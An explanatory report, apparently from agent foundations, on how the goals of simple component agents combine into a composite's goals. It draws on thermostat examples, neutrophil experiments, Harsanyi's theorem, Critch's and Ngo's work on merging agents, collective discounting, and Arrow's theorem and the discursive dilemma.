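# How the goals of simple agents combine into the goals of a complex agent

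## The question: how can a whole want what none of its parts wants?

Many things that pursue goals are made of smaller things that also pursue goals. An animal's body is made of cells, an ant colony of ants, and a company of people. The goals at the two levels are sometimes similar, but often they differ. For example, a white blood cell chases and swallows bacteria, while the person it belongs to may want to stay in and read a book, a goal that nobody could infer from the cell's behaviour.

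The pairing of the cell and the book comes from *Atoms to Agents As Filtered Through Some Tame Research-Creature*, a November 2025 blog post that calls the puzzle "the mystery of goal-aggregation". The post belongs to agent foundations, a field that tries to work out what all goal-pursuing systems have in common. It sorts such systems and their parts into three classes. Tools, such as hammers, bones and ribosomes (the molecular machines that build proteins in cells), have no goal of their own, though design or selection has fitted them to a purpose. Simple agents, such as bacteria, sea sponges, thermostats and rice cookers, act towards one fixed goal, possibly in addition to staying in one piece. Complex agents, such as foxes, people, corporations and nation-states, have several goals, which they rank, trade off and switch between.

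In this scheme, tools consist of other tools, down to atoms. Simple agents consist of tools and sometimes other simple agents, and complex agents can contain tools, simple agents and other complex agents. So at some level, simple agents, which each have a single goal, have to form a complex agent with many goals, and the author has no explanation for how this happens.

The post reconstructs from memory the ideas of John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on the mathematics of agency. It was written without consulting notes or videos or showing Wentworth the text, and it warns that it might be badly wrong in places. It is therefore poor evidence of what Wentworth thinks, though it states the problem well. The boundaries between its classes are also not sharp. The post counts viruses as marginal tools, and it grants that complex agents can combine into something simpler than themselves,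 as people do in a stampede, so a whole can lose goals as well as gain them.

The example would work about as well with a neuron as with a white blood cell, even though neurons contribute far more when someone picks up a novel. A neuron receives signals and either fires or doesn't, and it has no goal that involves novels.

### What counts as a goal

We need a meaning of "want" that applies to cells as well as people. In this report, an agent is a system whose behaviour we can predict well by assuming that it acts to bring about some outcome. Its goal is the outcome it keeps steering towards, by different routes, when something disturbs it. Neither definition requires consciousness. A composite is an agent whose parts include other agents, called its components (composites and components are sometimes called "superagents" and "subagents"). A mismatch occurs when a composite has a goal that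 doesn't resemble any of its components' goals.

Economics and AI theory often use "agent" in a stricter sense, to mean a system that maximises the expected value of a utility function. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. *Why Subagents?*, an essay on agents with parts, describes the usual case for modelling real systems this way. It rests on a family of theorems which hold that a system that maximises no utility function either wastes resources or lets others exploit it. Anything that reliably maximises a utility function is also an agent in the loose sense, but an agent in the loose sense may not maximise a utility function, so the loose sense is the safer place to start.

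To test whether a system has a goal under this definition, we can disturb it and see whether it reaches the same end by another route. McShea (2012), in *Upper-directed systems*, distinguishes two signs of a goal, persistence (returning to a path after an error) and plasticity (finding the same path from different starting points). A leaf in the wind shows neither. It goes wherever the wind goes, so *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* uses it as an example of plain external cause and effect.

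A ball in a bowl is a harder case, because it rolls back to the bottom whichever way we push it. Lee and McShea, in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, give the philosopher Ernest Nagel's reply, which compares the ball with a homing torpedo. When the target ship moves, the angle of the incoming sound changes, and several parts of the torpedo respond together to turn the rudder. Nothing inside the ball responds to anything. We can also test the ball from the outside. If we glue a ridge across the bowl, the ball stops behind it, whereas a mouse heading for cheese would go round.

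Neutrophils, the most common white blood cells, do fairly well on this test, and biologists already run something close to it. In *Dock2 generates characteristic spatiotemporal patterns of Rac activity*, the experimenters placed a needle leaking a chemical attractant about 20 micrometres from a neutrophil. In some runs they moved the needle a quarter of the way round the cell halfway through, to measure how well the cell could turn with it. Boneschansker, Jorgensen and colleagues (2018), in *Convergent and Divergent Migratory Patterns of Human Neutrophils inside Microfluidic Mazes*, put human neutrophils at the entrance of tiny mazes with 96 junctions and an attractant at the far end. The cells reached the far end by different routes, the shortest of which was 650 micrometres. Cells following LTB4, a signal that white blood cells release, covered 912 micrometres on average, and cells following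 fMLF, a bacterial product, covered 1,484.

A cell could take a long route just because it follows the chemical gradient imprecisely, so the mazes are weaker evidence of rerouting than a test with a moved needle would be. Many cells also never finished the maze. After three hours, 24 per cent of the loaded cells had crossed to the LTB4 and 13 per cent to the fMLF. With two other attractants, C5a and IL-8, 0.2 per cent crossed, and the cells mostly wandered near the entrance.

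Even "one fixed goal" slightly oversimplifies a neutrophil. *A Microfluidic Platform for Evaluating Neutrophil Chemotaxis* reports that when the bacterial attractant and IL-8 were set in opposite directions, the cells preferred the bacterial one, and more clearly at a higher dose. That looks like ranking and trading off, which the blog post reserves for complex agents. But the cells could also be using two clues to pursue one goal, since the bacterial product marks the target itself, while tissues release IL-8 to attract neutrophils from further away. The second reading seems more natural, and either way the cell's concerns are limited to chemistry and microbes.

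### Two thermostats in one room

A whole can settle on something that none of its parts seeks. Suppose two thermostats control the same room. Each has a setpoint, the temperature it works to hold, and heats or cools in proportion to how far the room is from that setpoint. The first has a setpoint of 19 degrees and a strength of 1, meaning it delivers one unit of heating or cooling per degree of difference. The second has a setpoint of 23 degrees and a strength of 3. For simplicity, no heat leaks through the walls.

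At temperature T the first delivers 1 × (19 − T) and the second 3 × (23 − T), where a negative number means cooling. The total is 88 − 4T, which is zero at T = 22. In general, for strengths k₁ and k₂ and setpoints s₁ and s₂, the room settles at

T = (k₁s₁ + k₂s₂) / (k₁ + k₂).

At 22 degrees the first thermostat is cooling with 3 units and the second is heating with 3 units, so the room is stable at a temperature that is neither machine's setpoint. Yet 22 passes the behavioural test. If an open window lowers the room to 20, the first machine cools by 1 unit and the second heats by 9. The net 8 units of heating are exactly what a single thermostat with strength 4 and setpoint 22 would deliver.

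The result depends on more than the setpoints. If both devices instead push harder the longer their error lasts, neither output can settle, because at any temperature at least one device still has an error. The outputs rise in opposition until one device reaches its maximum, and the other then brings the room to its own setpoint. If the device set to 19 reaches its maximum first, the room ends at 23.

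With the proportional thermostats, the whole differs from its parts in value, since neither machine is set to 22. With the second pair, the room ends up at one machine's setpoint. In both versions, the whole and its parts share a subject, temperature. The book example is much harder because the whole and its parts differ in subject. A weighted average of 19 and 23 can be 22, but there is no obvious way to average cells' preferences over chemical concentrations and get a preference for one novel over another.

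### Whether the whole's goal is only a description

Someone who could open windows and read a thermometer, but didn't know about the two machines, would conclude that the room had one thermostat set to 22. No such thermostat exists, so is 22 the room's goal, or only a convenient summary of how the two machines offset each other?

In *Hierarchical Agency*, a dialogue on agents composed of agents, Jan Kulveit admits to having no satisfactory account of what separates a real composite agent from agents that merely happen to be together. Kulveit instead uses a practical test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We can predict what something does from physics, from what it is designed to do, or by attributing beliefs and desires to it. If the last method works well for a collective, Kulveit treats the collective as an agent. Companies and ant colonies plausibly pass this test, while a random crowd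 in a shopping centre does not. *Mind Everywhere*, a 2026 paper on the biologist Michael Levin's framework, applies a similarly practical standard to living things, arguing that knowing an agent's capacities matters because it helps us explain, predict and manipulate the agent's behaviour.

By that standard, the room's 22 degrees counts as a goal, up to a point, because it predicts what follows any change in temperature. It doesn't reveal that two machines are using energy to oppose each other even when the temperature is steady, and it fails as soon as someone unplugs one of them. But a person's goals can also change when part of the brain stops working, so we can't rule out a goal just because it fails when a part is damaged.

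This standard may count too many things as agents. The *Atoms to Agents* post gives the example of a river, which flows toward the sea and goes through dams and levees if it can. We can treat the river as a simple agent and the people on its banks as an obstacle, or the people as the agent and the river as part of their environment, and the author sees no fact that settles which is right. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth describes the same problem for bacteria. The bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar by swimming on when the concentration is rising and, when it is falling, stopping, tumbling and setting off in a random direction. Biologists describe such a cell as gathering information and making decisions, but their models are ordinary equations for how chemical quantities change. Wentworth says nobody has a good way to work out the cell's goal from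 those equations.

The parts may not have goals either. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, a paper from May 2026, argues that an entity which can maintain itself and reproduce only within a larger unit is a poor candidate for having goals. It is better seen as part of a machine, and crediting it with a goal that belongs to the whole is a form of what the paper calls the metonymic fallacy. A white blood cell seems to be such an entity, since it lives as part of an animal. If so, there are no cell goals to combine, and the question becomes how a machine made of parts without goals comes to have any. Philip Ball, writing for the John Templeton Foundation in 2023 about a film of a neutrophil chasing a bacterium, leans the other way. He argues that people who accept purpose in their own behaviour have no obvious reason to deny it to simpler organisms. The disagreement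 is smaller than it looks, because the 2026 paper allows talk of goals as a useful shorthand. On the behavioural definition, the cell in the maze has a goal whether that goal ultimately serves the cell or the animal.

A reviewer of Kulveit's dialogue sketched a definition under which some groups definitely have no goal. A choice shows intent if some beliefs and some utility function would make it strictly better than every other available choice. Suppose two agents can each pick heads, tails or a coin flip, and both flip. Each agent's choice can show intent when considered alone. For example, if an agent wants the two results to match and believes the other would counter any fixed pick, flipping is its best option. But the pair's joint choice can't show intent, because flipping makes the four possible results equally likely, and their average value can't exceed the value of the best one,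 which the pair could have picked directly. If each agent makes a fixed pick instead, the pair's choice can show intent. The reviewer rightly considers the model extremely simplistic, but it is useful because the claim that a group has a goal can be false in it, which makes the claim more than a convenient description.

### Three candidate answers

If some wholes do have goals of their own, there are three possible explanations of where those goals come from. All three can be true of the same system to different degrees.

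The whole's goal may be a function of the parts' goals, usually taken to be a weighted sum of their utilities. If so, each part's goal and weight are enough to work out what the whole will seek. The two proportional thermostats fit this answer perfectly. It would gain support if the same rule kept giving the right answer for groups connected in different ways. Two groups that sought different things, even though their members had the same goals and weights, would count against it.

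Or the goal may come from how the parts interact. The two rooms above support this answer, since one ended at 22 and the other at 23 with the same setpoints. A defender of the function view can reply that the goals in the second room were really weighted by maximum power. That's fair, but one has to study the interaction to find the right weights, so the list of goals explains less of the result on its own. The cleanest evidence would be an experiment that changes only the connections or signals between the components and finds that the whole now pursues a different goal. Levin makes this kind of claim about living bodies, giving a large role to the electrical networks that connect cells.

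The remaining answer is that selection or learning sets the goal, and the parts serve as means. For example, a landlord could keep adjusting the two thermostats until the tenants stop complaining, which happens at 22. The formula still gives 22, but it no longer explains much, because the landlord would have brought almost any pair of machines to the same temperature. Finding that very different components arrive at the same goal under the same selection or reward would support this answer, as would finding that identical components arrive at different goals when the reward differs. *Selection processes for subagents* describes Wentworth's programme of "selection theorems" as a search for results of this general kind, about properties that agent-like systems must acquire once selection is strong enough.

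These answers overlap, because selection and learning can only work by changing the parts or the connections between them. We can still tell them apart by asking whether the information that specifies the whole's goal is in the components' goals, in the wiring, or in the history of what the surroundings rewarded. In the book example, the components' goals initially seem the least promising place to look, because no cell has a goal about books.

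Kulveit also sets three conditions for a theory of agents made of agents. First, it should describe the parts and the whole as the same type of thing, so that it can be applied again at the next level up. A theory in which agents vote and the outcome is a contract fails this condition, because a contract is not an agent. Second, it should be expressive enough to describe real situations, including conflict between levels and a whole that gains agency at its members' expense. Third, its objects should really be agents, with something in the mathematics that represents their goals and beliefs. Kulveit knows of no existing formalism that meets all three conditions. Cartesian frames, a construction by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, come close, but Kulveit thinks they suit actions better than goals.

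The proportional thermostats meet the first condition exactly, since two of them in one room make another proportional thermostat. They fail the second because the formula doesn't let the room act on its own thermostats, as a company acts on its employees when it tries to make them more loyal, and because the goal of the whole is still a temperature no matter how many thermostats one adds.

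## If the whole maximises a weighted sum of its parts' utilities

The idea that a whole's goal is a function of its parts' goals has a theorem in its favour. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave it as part of an argument for utilitarianism, so it was originally about a society and its members. The mathematics applies just as well to any composite and its components. It has three premises:

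1. Each component ranks its options, including gambles, by the expected value of a utility function uᵢ.
2. The composite does the same with a utility function U of its own.
3. If every component is indifferent between two options, so is the composite. This condition is called Pareto indifference.

All the agents must also agree on the probabilities in each gamble. It follows that

U = c + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

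or U = c + Σ wᵢuᵢ for short. Mongin (1994) counts this among the most fascinating results of early social choice theory, the field that studies how a group's choices relate to its members' preferences.

The constant c adds the same amount to every option, so it never affects a choice. The weights determine how much of one component's utility the composite will give up for a gain to another. The two proportional thermostats fit the formula. If the first has utility −(T − 19)² and weight 1, and the second has utility −(T − 23)² and weight 3, the weighted sum is highest at 22 degrees, where the room settles.

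The premises guarantee that some weights exist but don't determine their values. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary. We can multiply a component's utilities by ten, divide its weight by ten, and still describe the same composite, so "equal weights" means nothing until we have chosen the scales.

Pareto indifference allows negative weights. For example, a composite whose preferences are the reverse of its only component's satisfies the condition, because it is indifferent whenever the component is. Harsanyi also suggested a stronger condition, which makes every weight positive by requiring the composite to prefer any option that is better for some component and worse for none.

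### Why the combination has to be a sum

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem with an example in which fruit is given to two people. The following version is shorter. We scale each component's utility so that its worst outcome has utility 0 and its best has utility 1, and write (a, b) for an outcome worth a to the first component and b to the second. Pareto indifference means that the composite values any two outcomes with the same pair of numbers equally, so we can write its utility as U(a, b). We set U(0, 0) = 0.

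Now compare two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, heads gives (a, b) and tails gives (0, 0). In the second, heads gives (a, 0) and tails gives (0, b). The first component expects a/2 from either gamble and the second expects b/2 from either, so both are indifferent, and the composite must be too. Since the composite values a gamble at the average of its outcomes,

U(a, b) = U(a, 0) + U(0, b).

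Next, compare (a, 0) for certain with a gamble that gives (1, 0) with probability a and (0, 0) otherwise. The first component expects a from both, and the second expects nothing from either. The composite is again indifferent, so U(a, 0) = a × U(1, 0). The same argument works for the second component. If we call U(1, 0) and U(0, 1) the weights w₁ and w₂, then

U(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b.

This sketch assumes that every pair of utilities is possible, including the best outcome for one component together with the worst for the other. General proofs don't need that assumption.

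The argument depends mostly on the first comparison. In the first gamble, the components do well or badly together, while in the second, one or the other always loses out. A composite that cared about equality would prefer the first gamble. The premises rule out this preference because both components are indifferent between the two gambles.

### What a mismatch would require

Suppose that every cell in a reader's body is indifferent between two novels. Pareto indifference then implies that the reader is indifferent too. A composite that meets the premises can't care about a difference that none of its components care about. If a composite does care about such a difference, either it violates a premise or we have misdescribed its components' preferences.

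The conclusion that the reader has no favourite novel follows from Pareto indifference alone, so it would hold even if the reader didn't maximise expected utility. For example, a composite could rank outcomes by how well its worst-off component does. That isn't a weighted sum, but the composite would still have no favourite novel if its components were indifferent between novels. Dropping the expected-utility premise can change how a composite trades off its components' interests, but it can't give the composite a preference about something to which all its components are indifferent. Since readers do have favourite novels, either Pareto indifference fails or their cells aren't really indifferent.

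Perhaps a person's cells are not indifferent to which novel the person reads. An exciting novel changes hormone levels in the blood, which may slightly affect how well a white blood cell can hunt. But explaining the reader's preference this way requires giving the cell's utility a very large weight. Suppose catching a bacterium is worth one unit to the cell, and reading one novel rather than another is worth a millionth of a unit. For the novel to add one unit to the reader's utility, the cell's weight must be a million. The same weight applies to the rest of the cell's utility, so the reader would have to care a million times more about catching one bacterium than about the choice of novel. The utilities of billions of other cells could cancel this out, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to.

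Another possibility is that cells can't rank novels at all, which is different from being indifferent between them. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, extends the theorem to agents that can't rank every pair of options. Each agent then has a set of utility functions instead of one, and the composite's preferences still come from rules that are utilitarian in a generalised sense. But Pareto indifference doesn't apply to a pair of options that some component can't rank, so the composite could in principle prefer one novel to another even though its cells can't rank them.

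A white blood cell seems to be indifferent between two novels rather than unable to compare them. A small improvement to one option settles the choice for an indifferent agent, but often doesn't for an agent that can't compare the options. A white blood cell would presumably choose whichever novel came with a slightly better chance of catching a bacterium.

Harsanyi assumed Pareto indifference because he wanted to base moral judgements on individuals and exclude "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values". That is reasonable in a theory of ethics. For a body, the condition is an empirical claim that the body has no interests separate from those of its cells, and whether that is true is what we are trying to find out. The condition is more plausible when the components design the composite themselves, which cells don't do but partners do when they write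 a contract, because they have little reason to give it concerns that none of them share.

### An outcome that no weights select

Even when the whole and its parts share a subject, a weighted sum limits what the whole can choose. Suppose two components face three options with these utilities:

| Option | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the weights are w and 1 − w, with w between 0 and 1, the composite never chooses C, even though C looks like the natural compromise. A is worth w to the composite, B is worth 1 − w, and C is worth 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so A or B always beats C. C would win only if both weights were negative, and the composite would then be working against both of its parts.

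The components have no reason to regret this, because tossing a coin between A and B gives each an expected utility of 0.5, which is more than C gives either of them. If C gave each component 0.6 instead, any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. So maximising a weighted sum can select a compromise, but only one that is better than gambling between the components' preferred options.

This makes the weighted-sum view testable. If a composite reliably picks C when A, B and the coin toss are all available, it isn't maximising a weighted sum with positive weights.

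With equal weights, A, B and the coin toss between them are all worth 0.5 to the composite, so it has no reason to toss the coin rather than pick A. With unequal weights, it prefers either A or B to the toss. Anyone who thinks the composite should prefer the toss because it is fairer has to give up independence, an axiom of expected utility. Under this axiom, if one prospect is better than another, mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both doesn't change which is better. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite the economist Peter Diamond as someone who rejects the axiom.

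### Dividing a cake

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI, uses a similar case to argue that weighted sums are a poor model of how agents combine. Alice and Bob each have utility proportional to how much cake they get, and they want to merge into one agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. The merged agent gives all the cake to whoever has the higher weight. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent to who gets the cake, and the smallest bribe could make it give everything to one of them.

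Alice and Bob might like the merged agent to value fairness between them. But each only wants cake, so fairness would be a goal that neither part has, which the theorem doesn't allow. They could toss a coin to decide whom the agent will serve, but the loser would then have a strong reason to back out. Scott Garrabrant also rejects independence, because he thinks rational agents should be able to commit to values such as fairness.

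One reply is that the example is odd because the utilities are odd. If Alice values cake in proportion to its size, she is just as happy with a half chance of a whole cake as with half a cake for certain. The merged agent can then give the cake to whoever takes fewer resources to supply, and if that is equally likely to be either person, both expect slightly more than half. People usually get less from each extra slice, and in that case weighted sums do divide the cake. For example, if each person's utility is the square root of their share, equal weights give them half each, and weights of 2 and 1 give Alice four fifths.

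A more general reply uses the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes for which no available alternative is better for everyone. Two agents planning to merge should want to end up on the frontier, since otherwise a different merger would be better for both. Every point on the frontier maximises some weighted sum of their utilities.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves the mathematical part for two parties choosing a shared machine's policy, which is a rule for what it does in each situation. The proof assumes that the machine can pick between policies at random before it starts. We can plot each policy as a point, with one party's expected utility on each axis. Randomising between two policies gives every point on the line between them, so the region of possible results has no dents. We can therefore draw a straight line through any point on the region's outer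 edge so that the whole region lies on one side, and the slope of that line gives the weights. Option C in the table above lies in a dent between A and B, which the coin toss fills in.

Ngo accepts the geometry but doubts that real agents can reach the frontier. Agents usually have to ask each other what they want, and each has reasons to lie. Alice can claim that it is hard to get cake to her, or that she will be furious without it. Once she learns that all the cake is going to Bob, she has a reason to leave. Ngo compares this with a marriage. If each spouse makes some of the decisions, their choices will sometimes be inconsistent, which is inefficient. One spouse could decide everything more efficiently while giving proper weight to the other's interests, but few people would trust a spouse with that much power, because nothing would guarantee that their interests kept that weight. So both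 keep some control and accept the inefficiency. In Ngo's alternative, coalitional agency, the components agree on procedures for making decisions instead of on a single weighted sum.

One proposed solution to the trust problem is for the two agents to build a successor together, inspect it as they build it, and then hand their resources over to it. Ngo thinks this could work for agents whose utility functions are written out explicitly, but not for something like a neural network that nobody can interpret. Even with explicit utility functions, an agent could make its own goals more demanding before the merger to get a better deal.

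The frontier argument seems right about what components should want if they can check each other's goals and enforce an agreement, but Ngo seems right that they often can't. Cells don't bargain over what kind of body to form, so we can't use either argument to determine whether a body is on the frontier of its cells' utilities, and would have to measure it.

### Components that disagree about the facts

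Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Critch works out what a Pareto optimal policy for a shared machine requires when its two owners disagree about them. The machine must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. It must also change the parties' weights over time, multiplying each weight by the probability that the party gave to what the machine then observed.

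For example, suppose two components start with equal weights. One assigns a probability of 0.8 to rain tomorrow, and the other assigns 0.2. If it rains, the weights become 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which are then rescaled to 0.8 and 0.2 so that they add up to one. If it rains again the next day after the same forecasts, the weights become about 0.94 and 0.06. If the first day is dry instead, the weight of the component that expected rain drops to 0.2.

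This is the same arithmetic as Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, but here it changes how much each component's utility counts. When the components share the same beliefs, both weights are multiplied by the same number, so their ratio never changes and we get Harsanyi's formula.

Critch explains the shift as a bet. In his example, a robot will divide a cake between a different Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from no cake. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and 10 per cent sure that it will look green, and Bob believes the reverse. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Splitting the cake in half would give them 20 each.

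A robot with fixed weights can't do this well for both of them. Whatever the colour, it gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below a third, shares the cake if her weight is between a third and two thirds, and gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above two thirds. At the two boundaries it is indifferent between two of these options, but Critch shows that even then one of them expects at most 20.

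The bet is only attractive because Alice and Bob disagree. Someone who thought red and green were equally likely would expect the bet to give Alice and Bob 15 each, which is worse than sharing. At most one of them can be right about the sensors, so the policy is efficient in the weak sense that each person prefers it given their own beliefs. Critch's result also assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still hasn't changed its mind. Pareto optimality doesn't guarantee that the deal is reasonable, since a policy that serves Alice and ignores Bob is Pareto optimal too.

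Within those limits, the result describes a whole that behaves unlike its parts. The first composite's priorities would change with the weather, although neither component's utility function changes or needs to mention rain. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a later version of Critch's work, interprets the weights as subjective probabilities held by the composite. On this reading, the composite acts as if it were unsure which component was right about the world and about what to want, and as if the weather were evidence on both questions. Critch suggests that if a person's mind combined several outlooks in roughly this way, the shift in weights might feel like finding the answer to a moral question. The theorem shows what an efficient agreement between disagreeing parties would have to look like, but not that any mind works this way.

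### Components that differ in patience

Components can also agree on the facts and want the same things but differ in patience. Economists describe patience with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which an agent multiplies the value of a reward for each period of delay. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, show that a group whose members have different discount factors can reverse its choices even though no member does.

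A group has two components with equal weights and discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9. It can choose a reward worth 10 to each component now or one worth 13.5 to each next period. The later reward is worth 6.75 now to the impatient component and 12.15 to the patient one. The average is 9.45, which is less than 10, so the group takes the earlier reward.

If both rewards are one period further away, the 10 is worth 5 to the impatient component and 9 to the patient one, which averages 7. The 13.5 is worth 3.375 and 10.935 respectively, which averages 7.155, so the group plans to wait for the 13.5. But when the next period arrives, the group faces the original choice again. If it still uses equal weights, it takes the 10 instead of waiting as planned. Neither component's preference has changed, since the impatient one preferred the 10 at both times and the patient one preferred the 13.5.

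This happens because a reward's value to the impatient component shrinks faster with delay. The group multiplies values by 0.70 for the first period of delay, about 0.76 for the second and about 0.81 for the third, rising towards 0.9. It waits for the 13.5 only if this figure is above 10/13.5, or about 0.74. The group is therefore more impatient about close rewards than distant ones, which economists call present bias.

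The group can't avoid the problem by adopting the average discount factor, because it might then reject an option that every member prefers. Jackson and Yariv gave an example in a 2012 talk with the same title as their paper. Suppose one member has a discount factor of 0, so that only the present matters, and another has a factor of 1, so that all periods count equally. The first option yields 1 in each of three periods. The second yields 1.01, then 0.94, then 1.06. The first member prefers the second option, 1.01 to 1, and so does the second member, 3.01 to 3. But with a discount factor of 0.5, the first option is worth 1.75 and the second 1.745, so a group with the average factor would choose the first option, whereas a group that maximised the average of its members' utilities would choose the second.

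The published version, *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2015), proves that when members differ in patience, any method of combining their utilities that is Pareto efficient and doesn't follow just one member must be inconsistent over time. Voting fails in another way, by producing cycles.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that this result depends on Jackson and Yariv's requirement that the group judge the future in the same way in every period, which keeps the weights fixed. If the weights can change, the group can stick to its plans by multiplying each member's weight by that member's discount factor each period and rescaling the weights to sum to 1. In the example above, equal weights become about 0.36 and 0.64 after one period. The group then values the 13.5 at about 10.2, so it waits, as planned.

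This rule has the same form as Critch's, with discount factors in place of forecasts, and a similar drawback, since after ten periods the impatient component's weight has fallen to about 0.3 per cent. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the group owes its members. Millner and Heal imagine a planner who splits an inheritance equally between twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha. Ten years later Ada has spent much more of her share. A planner who still weighted the twins equally would want to redivide what is left, at Bertha's expense, while one whose weights had shifted towards Bertha would leave the division as it is.

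Jackson and Yariv suggest that a person may also be a group in this sense, made up of motives with different degrees of patience. This fits a well-known experiment they cite, in which most people preferred a $100 cheque today to a $200 cheque in two years, but preferred $200 in eight years to $100 in six. It also roughly predicts how people discount delayed rewards. If discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group's valuation of a reward falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the period in which it arrives and the present is period 1. This pattern is called hyperbolic discounting, and psychologists have often used it to describe human choices.

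Still, a reversal doesn't prove that someone has several competing motives. An agent with one goal might discount rewards because they could vanish before they arrive. If it doesn't know how likely that is, it also has to average over several discount factors, and it gets the same kind of curve. And people appear consistent in some simple laboratory tasks.

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) asked subjects to act as planners, choosing payments over time for other people whose discount factors differed. Three quarters of the planners showed present bias, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent over time. We would expect present bias from planners who add up utilities with fixed weights, although some subjects may have brought their own present bias to the task. About a third chose as if they were only adding up the group members' utilities,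 while the rest also seemed to care about how equally the payments were shared.

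## When the group has no single utility function

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group already maximises expected utility. Many groups don't, even when every member does, and then no set of weights on the members' utilities can describe what the group wants. This can happen in groups that vote, groups that have to agree on the facts, markets, and committees whose members can veto changes.

### Majorities that go in circles

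Suppose three components rank three options as follows:

| Component | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

If the group settles each pair of options by majority vote, it prefers A to B, because components 1 and 3 do. It also prefers B to C, because 1 and 2 do, and C to A, because 2 and 3 do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) credits this cycle to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. No utility function fits the group, because A would need a higher number than B, B than C, and C than A.

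The cycle makes the group easy to manipulate. If it compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, the option left until last always wins, so whoever sets the order decides the result. The group can also lose money. If it holds A, a majority would pay a penny to swap it for C, then a penny to swap C for B, and then a penny to swap B for A. The group is back where it started, minus three pennies. (This assumes that the members vote on each swap without thinking ahead.)

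With three voters and three options, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of strict rankings produce a cycle, or about 6 per cent. The proportion increases with the number of voters and options. It would be the probability of a cycle if every combination were equally likely, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, even small systematic departures from that can make cycles much rarer. Cycles can't occur if the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that the middle voter's favourite then beats every other option. Three thermostats with setpoints of 19, 21 and 26 degrees would therefore choose 21 by majority vote, whereas three proportional thermostats of equal strength with the same setpoints would settle at the average, 22.

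A cycle can also arise when different parts control different decisions. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, two people called Lewd and Prude have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, then to read it himself, then for nobody to read it. Prude would most like nobody to read it, then to read it himself, then for Lewd to read it. If each controls his own reading, the group ranks "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it", and "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it". But both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so a group that respects both their control and their agreement ranks the three outcomes in a cycle.

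### What Arrow's theorem adds

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could do better than majority voting. The rule would take each member's ranking of the options and produce a ranking for the group. Arrow wanted it to meet five conditions:

1. It works for any combination of rankings the members might have.
2. It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
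3. If every member strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. No member is a dictator, meaning someone whose strict preferences the group always shares.
5. The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five when there are more than two options. Majority voting fails the second. Most other familiar voting systems fail the fifth, including the Borda count, in which each voter gives the most points to their favourite, one fewer to the next, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example with 15 voters and four options in which z beats x by 52 points to 51. One voter then moves x from second place to first and z from third to fourth. That voter still ranks x above z, as before, and nobody else changes their ranking, but x now beats z by 52 to 51.

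Arrow's rules use only the order of each member's preferences, not their strength, because he thought comparing strengths between people made no sense. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a weighted sum of utilities, which does use strengths. So the theorem shows that members' rankings aren't enough to produce a coherent goal for the composite under his conditions, but it doesn't rule out such a goal.

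Arrow's conditions are also less compelling for bodies than for democracies. A body could have a dictator among its parts, and a rule for combining the goals of white blood cells needn't work for every conceivable goal. Arrow thought a rule only had to handle the preferences that might actually occur.

### Conclusions that most members reject

A group that acts for reasons needs beliefs as well as preferences, and these can also fail to combine. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, consider three members who each hold a consistent set of views about two claims, p and q:

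| Member | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the group adopts the majority view in every column, it accepts p, accepts q, and rejects "p and q". This is the discursive dilemma, which first came up in the study of courts. Suppose a defendant is liable if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant breached it (q). If the three judges vote directly on liability, they find the defendant not liable, but if they vote on the two premises and draw the conclusion, they find the defendant liable. The judges hold the same opinions in both cases, so the outcome depends on the voting procedure.

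List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. It affects every rule that accepts any consistent views from the members, ignores who holds which view, and treats every claim in the same way. No such rule can guarantee that the group's views are complete (the group accepts each claim or its negation), consistent, and closed under logic (the group accepts whatever follows from what it accepts).

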